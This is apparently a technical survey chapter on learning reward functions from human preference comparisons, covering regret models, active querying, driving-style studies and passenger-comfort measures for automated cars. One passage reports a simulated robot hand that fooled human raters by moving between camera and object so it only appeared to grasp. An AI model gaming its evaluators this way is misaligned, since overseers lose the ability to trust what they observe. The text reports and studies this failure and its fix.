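The Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues use it, assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people also consider the situation at the clip's start and end. Their main example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, although it contains the only damage.

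They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest return that the car can expect from state s onwards. If actions have certain results, then

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

The probability of preferring clip 1 is again a logistic function, now of regret₂ − regret₁. Suppose that a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 5:

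| Clip | Sum of rewards | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A person who judged the clips by their summed rewards would prefer the first more than 99% of the time, but a person who judged them by regret would almost always prefer the second.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a second version of the formula scores each action by its expected result. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

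Knox and colleagues compared the two assumptions using answers from people recruited online, who watched clips of a delivery vehicle that had to reach a destination on a small grid and avoid sheep. Regret predicted their answers better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. Knox and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited answers based on regret, a program can always recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

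This is less clear for a backflip. To judge regret, a person needs to know the best behaviour, which is easy to work out on a small map but hard to work out for a one-legged robot about to jump. Instructions also affect how people judge. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and, in the video games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Contractors who followed these instructions were judging roughly by the sum of rewards.

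Even if people do judge by regret, the usual method can still work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what it learns in that case. The result is an estimate of the advantage of each action:

A*(s, a) = (expected return after action a, with the best behaviour from then on) − V*(s)

The best action in a state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. If a robot treats the exact advantage as its reward, the highest possible return is 0, and only a policy that always takes a best action achieves it. The best policies therefore stay the same. The advantage is also the original reward plus the kind of safe shaping Ng, Harada and Russell described, with V* as Φ, the measure of how promising a state is. On 100 small tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from the estimated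 advantage than from the true reward.

The estimated rewards contain errors, though, which can affect whether the robot ever finishes. If a robot can drive in a circle and the estimated rewards around it add up to 0.1 instead of a negative number, the robot gains by circling forever. If every possible circle has a negative sum, the robot ends the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue.

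Knox and colleagues compared robots that used the estimated advantage as a reward with robots that took the action with the highest estimate. The two did equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, whether the total reward around the best circle was positive or negative correctly predicted which would do better. Extending the clips past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for the added steps, makes the errors smaller but does not remove them. All the answers in these tests came from a program that judged by regret, so the results apply to people only if they judge the same way.

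### Misleading features and hidden details

A reward model can also fit the answers by relying on something that often accompanies good behaviour. Suppose a passenger prefers gentle drives, and the gentle drives in the clips were mostly on empty roads. A reward for empty roads would fit the passenger's answers just as well as a reward for gentle braking, and a car trained on it might take long detours to avoid traffic.

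In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) call this causal confusion. They cite experiments by Tien and colleagues in which it occurred even with thousands of comparisons, especially when the data contained irrelevant features and the reward model was large.

Asking about new clips during training partly solves this problem. Once the car starts to take detours, passengers can reject them, just as the person rejected the robot that kept crouching. This method requires extra comparisons and fails if people can't see what is wrong in a clip.

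OpenAI reports such a failure with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand fooled the people comparing clips by moving between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Once the developers noticed the problem, they solved it by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

Some important quantities are not visible in a video. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties from their tests because people cannot see torque. A passenger watching a recording of a drive would have the same limitation, because they could not feel the jolt when the car brakes.

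### Reasons and highlights

A person who says why they prefer a clip gives more information than a bare choice. Holk and colleagues use typed reasons to find the moments that mattered:

1. A person chooses between two clips and can type a reason. One participant wrote that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace."
2. A language model, GPT-4, matches the reason to a list of features: distance to people, distance to the goal and speed. For each one mentioned, it notes whether the value was high or low and whether the person approved. Here it found a large distance to people and a low speed, both good.
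3. A program searches the preferred clip for the stretch where the robot was furthest from people, and for the one where it was slowest. These stretches are the highlights.
4. Besides fitting the choices, training raises the predicted reward in the approved highlights and lowers it in the others.

A highlight helps narrow down the undetermined step rewards. If the person gives the jump as their reason, rewards of (1, 2) fit better than (3, 0).

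In one test, a simulated robot called Pepper had to pass between three people to reach a star. Each participant in two groups of 20 compared 20 pairs of clips, giving 400 answers per group. Only one group could type reasons, and they did so for 61% of their preferences. The robot trained with highlights levelled off at a reward just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone.

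Typing takes time, so answering the same number of comparisons doesn't always take the same effort. Holk and colleagues did not test whether the second group would have caught up by answering more questions, but in simulations their method learned faster from 200 comparisons than the usual method did from 400. The program that supplied the reasons in these simulations used features very close to the true reward, such as forward speed in a running task, which probably made the highlights unusually helpful.

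The language model was a weak point. Judged against a human reader, it identified the right feature 86% of the time and correctly identified whether the person approved 77% of the time. The person had not mentioned about 12% of the features it reported. It had the most trouble with speed, perhaps because going fast helps the robot arrive and going slowly makes people feel safer. The engineers also choose the list of features, so reasons about anything else have no effect.

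Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced typed reasons with labels that people can tick, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". They collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Both attempts in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. The reward model learned to predict the ticked reasons as well as the choice:

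loss = choice loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation

The model's reason loss is large when it gives a low probability to the reasons people ticked. A label pushes the model to represent things like clearance, though it does not mark a moment in the attempt as a highlight does.

The regularisation term penalises large rewards and sudden changes between steps, so it favours the smaller and smoother of two reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well. For the two-step clip, the penalty is 13.5 for (3, 0), 3.5 for (1, 2) and lowest, at 2.25, for (1.5, 1.5). The term therefore spreads the credit as evenly as the answers allow, which avoids extreme guesses but does not identify which moment was good.

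Nayak and colleagues added the learned reward to a written task reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and trained the robot on the sum. Three people then compared the drives without knowing which method produced each one. The table shows how often the robot succeeded and how often the three people preferred its drives.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
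|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices clearly improved the results. But regularisation, which requires nothing from the people giving feedback, helped at least as much, both in success rate and in how often people preferred the drives. Adding reasons to regularisation raised the success rate at the lower weight, reduced it at the higher one and left preferences almost unchanged. The robot did keep further from obstacles when choices, reasons and regularisation were combined. The case for collecting reasons is therefore weak in this experiment, though it involved only one simple task and three judges.

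People can also ask for a change directly, as with the softer footsteps in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*. In the paper's lane-changing task, users could ask for sharper or gentler steering and for more or less distance to the car behind. They reached the desired lane change after 3 to 7 requests on average, depending on the version of the method, while a method based on comparisons needed 162 answers. However, two of the four versions failed in 10% or 30% of the trials, whereas comparisons always succeeded in this task. Requests work only for qualities that the machine has already learned to recognise, and teaching it two such qualities took around 200 labelled clips.

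## Learning a driver's priorities from pairwise questions

Teaching Hopper to backflip took 900 comparisons, and few passengers would judge 900 pairs of drives to get a car that suits them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduce the number in two ways. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, so their program only has to learn the weights. The program also generates each pair of drives to make the answer as informative as possible.

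### A belief about the weights

The features describe the car's position in its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance to other cars. The return is the weighted sum of their totals over the whole drive. The program starts with a belief, which is a probability for every possible set of weights, and updates it after each answer with Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × probability of the answer if w is right

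The last factor can come from the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the returns of the two drives.

The braking example has a single unknown weight. Suppose that w can only be 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, that all three are equally likely at first, and that a passenger prefers the gentle stop (Drive A) to the emergency stop (Drive B). The return of A exceeds that of B by 90w − 4, which gives these numbers:

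| w | Belief before | Chance of preferring A | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 33% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 62% | 21% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 99% | 33% | 58% |

The products add up to 57%, and dividing each by this sum gives the new beliefs. The lowest weight is now unlikely but still possible, because people sometimes answer against their usual preferences. If the passenger had chosen the emergency stop, the beliefs would be 70%, 29% and 0.5%.

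### Computing the next question

The two leading candidates, 0.05 and 0.1, both predict that the passenger prefers Drive A to Drive B. The program can construct a better second question, one on which their predictions differ. It compares Drive A with a new drive in which the car cruises for 3.75 seconds, then brakes at 6 m/s² for 2.5 seconds and also stops at the line. The chance that the passenger prefers Drive A to this new drive is 8%, 41% or 95%, depending on w. If they choose Drive A again, the belief in 0.1 rises to 78%. If they choose the new drive, the belief in 0.05 rises to 73%.

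Real questions are harder to construct, since the scene contains other moving cars and both trajectories must be physically possible for the car. Sadigh and colleagues use a numerical optimiser to search for the pair of trajectories whose comparison is expected to remove the most "volume" from the belief. In the table, the products add up to 57% after the answer "A", so that answer removes 43% of the volume, and "B" would remove the other 57%.

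In simulated driving, this method approached the correct weights faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions it needs. When they tried it with people, it learned similar reward functions for different participants. Perhaps people largely agree about staying in the lane and keeping away from other cars, or perhaps the features were too coarse to capture their disagreements.

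The program must process each answer before computing the next question, so the person has to wait. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes a version that computes several questions at once. This takes less computing time per question, but the person may have to answer more questions, because the program chooses each batch without knowing the answers to any of the questions in it.

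### Questions that people can answer

Removing volume is a flawed aim. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a question with two identical drives gets the highest possible score. Each answer has a probability of 50% whatever the weights are, so either answer removes half the volume. But both answers remove the same share from every candidate set of weights, so the belief doesn't change.

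Less extreme versions of this problem also waste people's time. Suppose a car has to find out how fast a passenger wants to merge, and every speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two drives apart.

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume with information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if w were known

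The first term is large when the program can't predict the answer. The second is large when even someone who knew the passenger's exact weights w couldn't predict it, because the passenger finds the two drives about equally good. A useful question therefore has a large first term and a small second one. One comparison can yield at most 1 bit, which happens when both answers are equally likely and knowing w would determine the answer.

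The table shows both measures for the braking example, assuming the three weights are equally likely. Drive C, the compromise, brakes at 2.5 m/s².

| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.49 | 0.49 bits |
| B or C | 0.38 | 0.29 bits |
| A or C | 0.38 | 0.03 bits |
| Two identical drives | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The question comparing identical drives scores highest on volume removal, and the second and third questions score equally. The third has almost no information gain, because a passenger would probably choose C under all three weights. Information gain takes about as much computing time as volume removal.

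The same measure can indicate when to stop. The designer sets the minimum number of bits each question must be expected to provide, and the program stops when no question meets its minimum. If the minimum depends on how long a question takes to answer, the designer has to decide how many bits justify a minute of the passenger's time.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their approach in simulations and in two studies where people taught a robot arm. The approach learned more efficiently than the alternatives, and the participants preferred it. However, the participants were not judging drives, and the two studies also included demonstrations, so the easier questions were not the only change.

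### Starting from a demonstration

Jeon and colleagues found in simulations that demonstrations help most early on and comparisons later. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses demonstrations to form an initial estimate of the reward function and then refines it with comparisons. The method was more efficient than comparisons alone in numerical experiments, and people preferred it to learning from demonstrations alone.

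Bıyık and colleagues use the same order and link demonstrations to weights with the exponential formula from inverse reward design. With a higher β, the program treats the demonstrations as more reliable. They proved that when the program selects questions by information gain, collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration is equally informative at either point, but the program can choose better questions once it has the demonstration.

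The proof assumes that demonstrations are noisy attempts at what people want. That is reasonable for a robot arm, which people operate clumsily. Most adults can drive well enough to demonstrate a style, but they may prefer a different style as passengers.

### Whether people want a car to drive as they do

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and stopping at a red light. At a later date, the same students rode as passengers through six of these tasks, which the researchers combined into four. They experienced four driving styles:

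- their own
- another participant's
- an aggressive one
- a defensive one

Basu and colleagues did not tell the students that one of the styles was their own. To make it harder to recognise, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out the small sideways movements caused by the simulator's sensitive steering. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also computed a defensiveness score from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

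Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), though the difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one task. In a third task, where a slowing car forced a lane change, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own, because several of them had driven more cautiously than the defensive car.

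Most of them also misjudged how they drive. In each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and the correlation between their preferred style and the one they believed was theirs was 0.86. But the correlation between their believed and actual styles was only 0.40. One student said of their own driving, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably." Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the 0.86 correlation would also appear if people first decide which style they like and then assume it is theirs.

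The study was small, and its main test treats about 60 choices as independent although they came from 15 people. The simulator didn't move, so the students could not feel hard braking. Feeling it might have strengthened their preference for the defensive car. They also chose from four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted.

In a survey, 352 people answered the same questions about their own driving and about how a self-driving car should behave. Most wanted a less aggressive version of the driving they had described. This supports the main finding, but not the idea that people want the style they believe is theirs. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, and such descriptions were unreliable in the simulator.

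A demonstration can mislead the program if people drive more aggressively than they want to be driven. Suppose a passenger would like Drive A but brakes as in Drive B when driving. If the program treats this as a choice of B over A, it assigns the weights 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 probabilities of 70%, 29% and 0.5%. When the passenger then compares the two drives and picks A, the probabilities become 27%, 71% and 2%. Without the demonstration, the same answer gave 6%, 36% and 58%.

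More comparisons would eventually outweigh the demonstration. A smaller β also helps, but it treats the difference between how people drive and how they want the car to drive as random error, whereas Basu and colleagues found that this difference mostly goes in one direction. For driving style, it may be better to begin with comparisons, or to use demonstrations only for tasks such as staying in the lane, where people are less likely to want the car to drive differently from them.

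The preferences also varied between tasks, and a driver's priorities may change during a single drive, for example if they become impatient behind a slow car. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that combining demonstrations with comparisons requires a reward function that stays the same. One set of weights might still work if the features describe the situation well enough, for example by counting braking in heavy traffic separately from other braking.

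### Asking more than which drive is better

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) supplements the comparisons with questions about the features. The answers help show which difference between two drives mattered, as the typed reasons did for the robot Pepper. In simulations, the program learned faster from the richer questions than from comparisons alone. In a laboratory study of driving style, participants preferred the car trained on the reward function from the richer questions.

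People can also indicate how strongly they prefer a drive. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice with a slider. In the braking example, Drive A is better than Drive B by 0.5 points if w is 0.05 and by 5 points if w is 0.1. A passenger would probably choose A in both cases, but would move the slider much further in the second. This only works if the program can interpret the slider, since two people may move it different distances for the same difference in points.

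Neither kind of answer can correct the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum. With the distance to the car ahead as a feature, a weighted sum makes a larger gap always better or always worse. Most passengers presumably dislike a gap of 5 metres, but they may also dislike one of 200 metres if other cars keep cutting in. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a learned curve that can rise to a peak and fall again. An engineer could instead add the squared gap as a second feature, but would first have to notice the problem.

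The flexible curve still depends on features chosen by hand. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, a neural network learns additional features from the comparisons, together with their weights. The network could in principle learn that passengers mind sudden jolts, which the braking formula leaves out, if its inputs contain enough information to calculate them. But it has more parameters to fit from the same answers, so it loses some of the advantage of having only a few weights. The software library *APReL* (2021) implements many of the methods for choosing questions, so researchers can compare them on the same task.

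### How accurate the weights have to be

A car can also use a learned reward function to predict what another driver will do. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), examines how large an error in this function the car can tolerate. Suppose the learned return of any trajectory differs from the true one by less than δ. The other driver might then choose any trajectory whose learned return is within 2δ of the highest, because that trajectory's learned return may be up to δ too low and the highest may be up to δ too high. A program searches these trajectories for the one that is worst for the car.

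In a simulated lane change, the car stayed safe until δ reached 0.11. At a simulated intersection, the limit was only 0.025, and the two cars collided when δ was 0.05.

Comparisons can provide an estimate of δ. If the learned function gives trajectory B a return 0.1 higher than trajectory A, but the person prefers A, then the errors for the two trajectories must differ by more than 0.1. From 100 such comparisons, Sadigh estimated how the errors are distributed and set δ to 0.1, with a stated confidence of 0.74. With that bound, the car was safe in the lane change but not at the intersection, so the same learned function can be accurate enough for one manoeuvre but not for another. Sadigh also points out that the comparisons measure what people prefer, which may differ from how they drive. The simulator study found such a difference, so an estimate based on preferences could be wrong about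 the driver in the next lane.

### Scoring an engineer's weights against preferences

Comparisons can also help an engineer who prefers to set the weights by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give engineers a score for how well their current weights agree with a person's comparisons:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

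P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it is (P − Q) / (P + Q).

For example, suppose a passenger likes Drive C best, then A, then B, which gives three pairs. With w = 0.02, the formula ranks only one pair correctly, so the coefficient is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. With w = 0.03, it ranks two correctly and the coefficient is 0.33. The coefficient is the same, 1, for any w between 0.044 and 0.133, because it doesn't measure how much better one drive is than another. However, an engineer can use it to see whether a change has helped without training a new policy.

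Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning tried this in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They set eight weights for features the researchers had chosen. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of these pairs with the preferred clip marked. All participants could see the returns their weights gave the clips, but only one group also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained landers on each participant's final weights.

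| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 20% | 63% |
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| Average number of adjustments | 49.6 | 44 |

The differences in landings and workload were statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. In the group without the coefficient, the average success rate was 20% with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which means that almost all of the group's success came from one participant's weights. Participants in this group could have counted the agreements from the returns, so the benefit of the coefficient came from summarising them in a single number. The coefficient did not save much work, since people still adjusted their weights about 44 times.

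### Learning weights from the same score

Muslimani and colleagues therefore let a program adjust the weights. The coefficient changes in jumps when a pair switches order, which gives the program no direction in which to improve. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, is smooth:

loss = 1 − average of y · tanh(α · (return₁ − return₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory, −1 if they preferred the second and 0 for a tie. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply.

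This loss treats answers that contradict the current weights differently from cross-entropy, the loss used in the backflip experiment. Suppose the person prefers the first trajectory, but the current weights put its return 5 points below the other's. With cross-entropy, this answer has nearly the strongest possible influence on the weights. With Soft-TAC and α = 1, it has almost none, because tanh is nearly flat there. This is helpful if the answer was a mistake or depended on something the features leave out, but it could be harmful if the answer was right and the weights were badly wrong.

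In Lunar Lander, the program learned from all 148 comparisons. The landers succeeded 72% of the time with Soft-TAC and 60% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every failed attempt with cross-entropy ended in a crash, compared with about 37% of failed attempts with Soft-TAC. In the other Soft-TAC failures, the lander came down safely outside the flags. The simulator's own hand-written reward function led to a successful landing every time.

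The researchers then used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, they labelled the drive with the shorter lap time as better in each pair of recorded drives. From 1,429 comparisons, the program learned one weight, for progress along the track, while the other weights stayed fixed. The trained policies drove all 552 cars in the game.

| Reward function | Weight on progress | Average lap time | Incomplete laps |
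|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 275.7 s | 18 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | about 0.5 | 277.5 s | 38 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | about 7 | 270.0 s | 2 |

With cross-entropy, the weight on progress stopped rising at about 0.5 because a minority of comparisons, which no value of that weight could fit, cancelled out the others. Soft-TAC largely ignored those comparisons.

For races against other cars, the program learned a weight for overtaking and a weight for collisions from 118 comparisons. The researchers ordered the recorded drives from aggressive to timid using measurements such as overtaking attempts and collisions. When timid driving counted as better, Soft-TAC learned a collision penalty of about 2.4, compared with 0.8 for cross-entropy and 0.5 by default. Cars trained on the Soft-TAC reward function overtook, collided and left the track less often than those trained on the other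 two.

These experiments show that the method can recover a known driving style, but not that it can learn what a passenger wants, because the labels came from lap times and other measurements rather than from people's opinions of the drives. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

When aggressive driving counted as better, both losses reduced the collision penalty to about zero. The cars trained with Soft-TAC hit others and left the track more often than the rest, but did not finish in a worse position. This is harmless in a game, but on a road, a passenger's preference for bold driving would have removed the penalty for hitting other cars.

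## Passenger comfort: physical limits and people's reports

Comparisons can show how much a feature should count, but somebody has to choose the features first. For comfort, engineers usually choose measurements of how the car moves. If these measurements captured everything that bothers passengers, comfort would be much like a target speed, with known quantities to keep within known limits.

### Acceleration, jerk and vibration

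Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, in m/s². It is longitudinal when the car speeds up or brakes, and lateral when it turns. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³. If braking in Drive A reaches 1.5 m/s² in half a second, the jerk during that half second is 3 m/s³. In Drive B, the emergency stop, it would be 15 m/s³.

ISO 2631, an international standard, has a measure for the vibration that reaches a seated person. A filter first gives each frequency in the car's acceleration a weight, because people tolerate some frequencies better than others. The measure is the root mean square of the filtered acceleration ã over a ride of length T:

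a = √( (1/T) · ∫ ã(t)² dt )

Averaging suits constant shaking but can hide a single bad moment. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² for 2 seconds in an otherwise perfectly smooth ten-minute ride has a root mean square of only 0.29 m/s² without the filter. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a related measure for motion sickness, which doesn't divide by T, so it grows with the length of the ride. The paper also measures jerk separately, because people are particularly sensitive to changes in acceleration.

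Published limits for jerk differ widely. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the comfort limit at 0.9 m/s³. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) calls jerk comfortable up to 1 m/s³, acceptable up to 2 and unsafe above that. ISO 22179, a standard for adaptive cruise control, sets a limit between 2.5 and 5 m/s³ for braking, depending on speed. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* that the ISO standard gives no empirical grounds for these values.

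Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers process their measurements, because smoothing removes short peaks of jerk. In a study of Swedish trains, the threshold for uncomfortable jerk was about 0.4 to 0.6 m/s³ with one filtering method and about 1.2 m/s³ with another.

Driving benchmarks, which score automated drivers on standard sets of traffic scenes, combine several limits. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) lists six quantities in a common comfort check: longitudinal and lateral acceleration, longitudinal jerk, total jerk, the car's turning rate and how quickly that rate changes. The check is pass or fail, so a drive just inside the limits scores the same as a very gentle one. A newer check compares what consecutive plans specify for the same moment and penalizes a car whose plans keep changing.

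Comfort has a fairly small influence on a benchmark score documented by the Autoware Foundation, which develops open driving software. Progress and time to collision have a weight of 5 each, while lane keeping and the two comfort checks have a weight of 2 each. A drive that fails both comfort checks therefore loses a quarter of the weighted points.

### Ratings from a moving simulator

De Winkel and colleagues wanted limits based on what people report. They seated 23 university staff and students in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed while the platform gave them 136 short pushes forward, backward, left or right, in random order. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³.

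People rated each push relative to an average one, which counted as 100, so a push that felt twice as uncomfortable got 200. Afterwards, they said which numbers matched each of seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible". This let the researchers compare ratings from people who had used different scales.

Discomfort increased roughly linearly with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23 people. The table lists the highest peak acceleration (in m/s²) for each label, for smooth pushes with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

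| Label | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Anything stronger was "terrible". Braking accelerates passengers backward, so by this table even Drive A, with its steady 1.5 m/s², is a bad ride. That seems too strict for a gentle stop at a red light. The participants could not see or predict the pushes, and some said this was uncomfortable in itself. They may also have spread their labels over the range of pushes they felt. The order of the directions is probably more reliable than the exact limits.

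The effect of jerk was unexpected. Higher jerk made the pushes more comfortable for 12 people and less comfortable for 6. The likely reason is that a push with the same peak acceleration but a higher jerk is also shorter. For the smooth pushes, the duration is

T = 2π · (peak acceleration) / (peak jerk)

With a peak acceleration of 1.1 m/s², a push lasts 0.86 seconds at a jerk of 8 m/s³ and 0.46 seconds at 15 m/s³. Some participants said the shortest pushes were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. The experiment can't separate the effects of jerk and duration, so it doesn't show that jerk is harmless.

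People also disagreed about direction, with 12 finding backward pushes worse than forward ones and 6 finding them better. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain why people reacted differently to jerk. As with the exoskeleton wearers, a single set of reward weights would be wrong for some passengers.

The ISO 2631 vibration measure predicted the ratings poorly. For the median participant, it explained 24% of the variation, compared with 75% for a formula that used peak acceleration, jerk, direction and the shape of the push. The formula had an advantage because it used several inputs fitted to each person. But the same standard's model for shocks, which reduces each push to one number like the vibration measure, explained 61%. The vibration measure predicts more discomfort at higher frequencies, but these participants reported less. It may still work for sustained vibration, which it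 was made for.

### The same braking with and without a pedestrian

Knox and colleagues tried to define passenger experience as a feature for a driving reward. As an example of what other features miss, they describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The driver has seen the obstacle and the stop is safe, but for a moment the passenger doesn't know that.

Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, tested how much such worries matter. They put 32 people in a simulator that reproduced the motion of a real car as it took a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign. Unlike the students in Basu and colleagues' study, these participants could feel the braking. The drive had a calm and a dynamic version, each with and without a pedestrian crossing at the sign. Participants used a knob to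 rate their comfort continuously from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

The pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic drive but made no significant difference in the calm one. Apart from the waiting time at the sign, the accelerations with and without the pedestrian were identical, so no formula based on acceleration and jerk could produce this difference. Van Elburg and colleagues attribute it to people imagining what would happen if the car failed to stop.

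The effect may be smaller in ordinary traffic. Before the last four of eight rides, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant then found a ride more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that it was the same ride.

An engineer could add features for such situations, such as the distance to a pedestrian. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and Solernou, 2025) studies both a car's motion and the distances it keeps. But every new feature needs a weight, and the list of features may never be complete.

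Another option is to measure the experience directly. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers for a rating after each ride, but people's reports are biased and a survey on every trip would be a nuisance. They suggest that observing whether passengers use the service again might be better. This avoids surveys, but people also choose a taxi by its price and waiting time, and a cancelled account doesn't show which moment of which ride was unpleasant.

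The knob shows when passengers feel discomfort, but they are unlikely to want to operate one on everyday trips. Van Elburg and colleagues therefore also tried to detect discomfort from facial expressions. They analysed 24 participants in the most uncomfortable condition, the dynamic drive with the pedestrian. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction. Eight of the other nine looked happy, and fear was never the main expression.

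Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, was more useful. A neural network that used only this signal predicted the knob's position with an average error of 1.66 points. With only the car's accelerations, the error was 1.33 points, and combining the two did not reduce it. This comparison is biased towards the accelerations, because the network had been trained on the same drives.

### Charging for discomfort

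Engineers can use physical measurements of comfort in training despite these gaps, and the most common way is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses

comfort reward = −⅓ · (acceleration / 8 + steering rate / its maximum + jerk / (8 / Δt))

where Δt is the time between steps and 8 m/s² is the maximum acceleration. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the maximum jerk is 80 m/s³. Braking at 1.5 m/s² then costs 0.06 points per step, and a jerk of 3 m/s³, which exceeds several of the published comfort limits, costs only 0.01. The maxima are far beyond what passengers find comfortable, so an unpleasant jolt is almost free.

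*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a larger penalty for speeding up than for slowing down. This could be sensible for safety, since a large penalty for braking might make a car brake too late. As a measure of comfort, it conflicts with the simulator ratings, in which people tolerated backward pushes slightly less than forward ones.

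Whatever formula is used for the discomfort penalty, a trained car will still drive harshly whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty subtracts. That gain might come from preventing a collision, but also from saving a few seconds at a junction.

### Removing uncomfortable actions

Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, instead prevent the policy from choosing uncomfortable actions. They use PufferDrive, a simulator with traffic scenes from Waymo recordings. Every tenth of a second, the policy picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering rates, giving 91 possible actions.

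Normally nothing restricts how much one action can differ from the last, so a car can go from full braking to full throttle in a single step. Policies trained this way went beyond even aggressive human driving on more than a quarter of their steps, and their worst jerk was about 46 times the limit.

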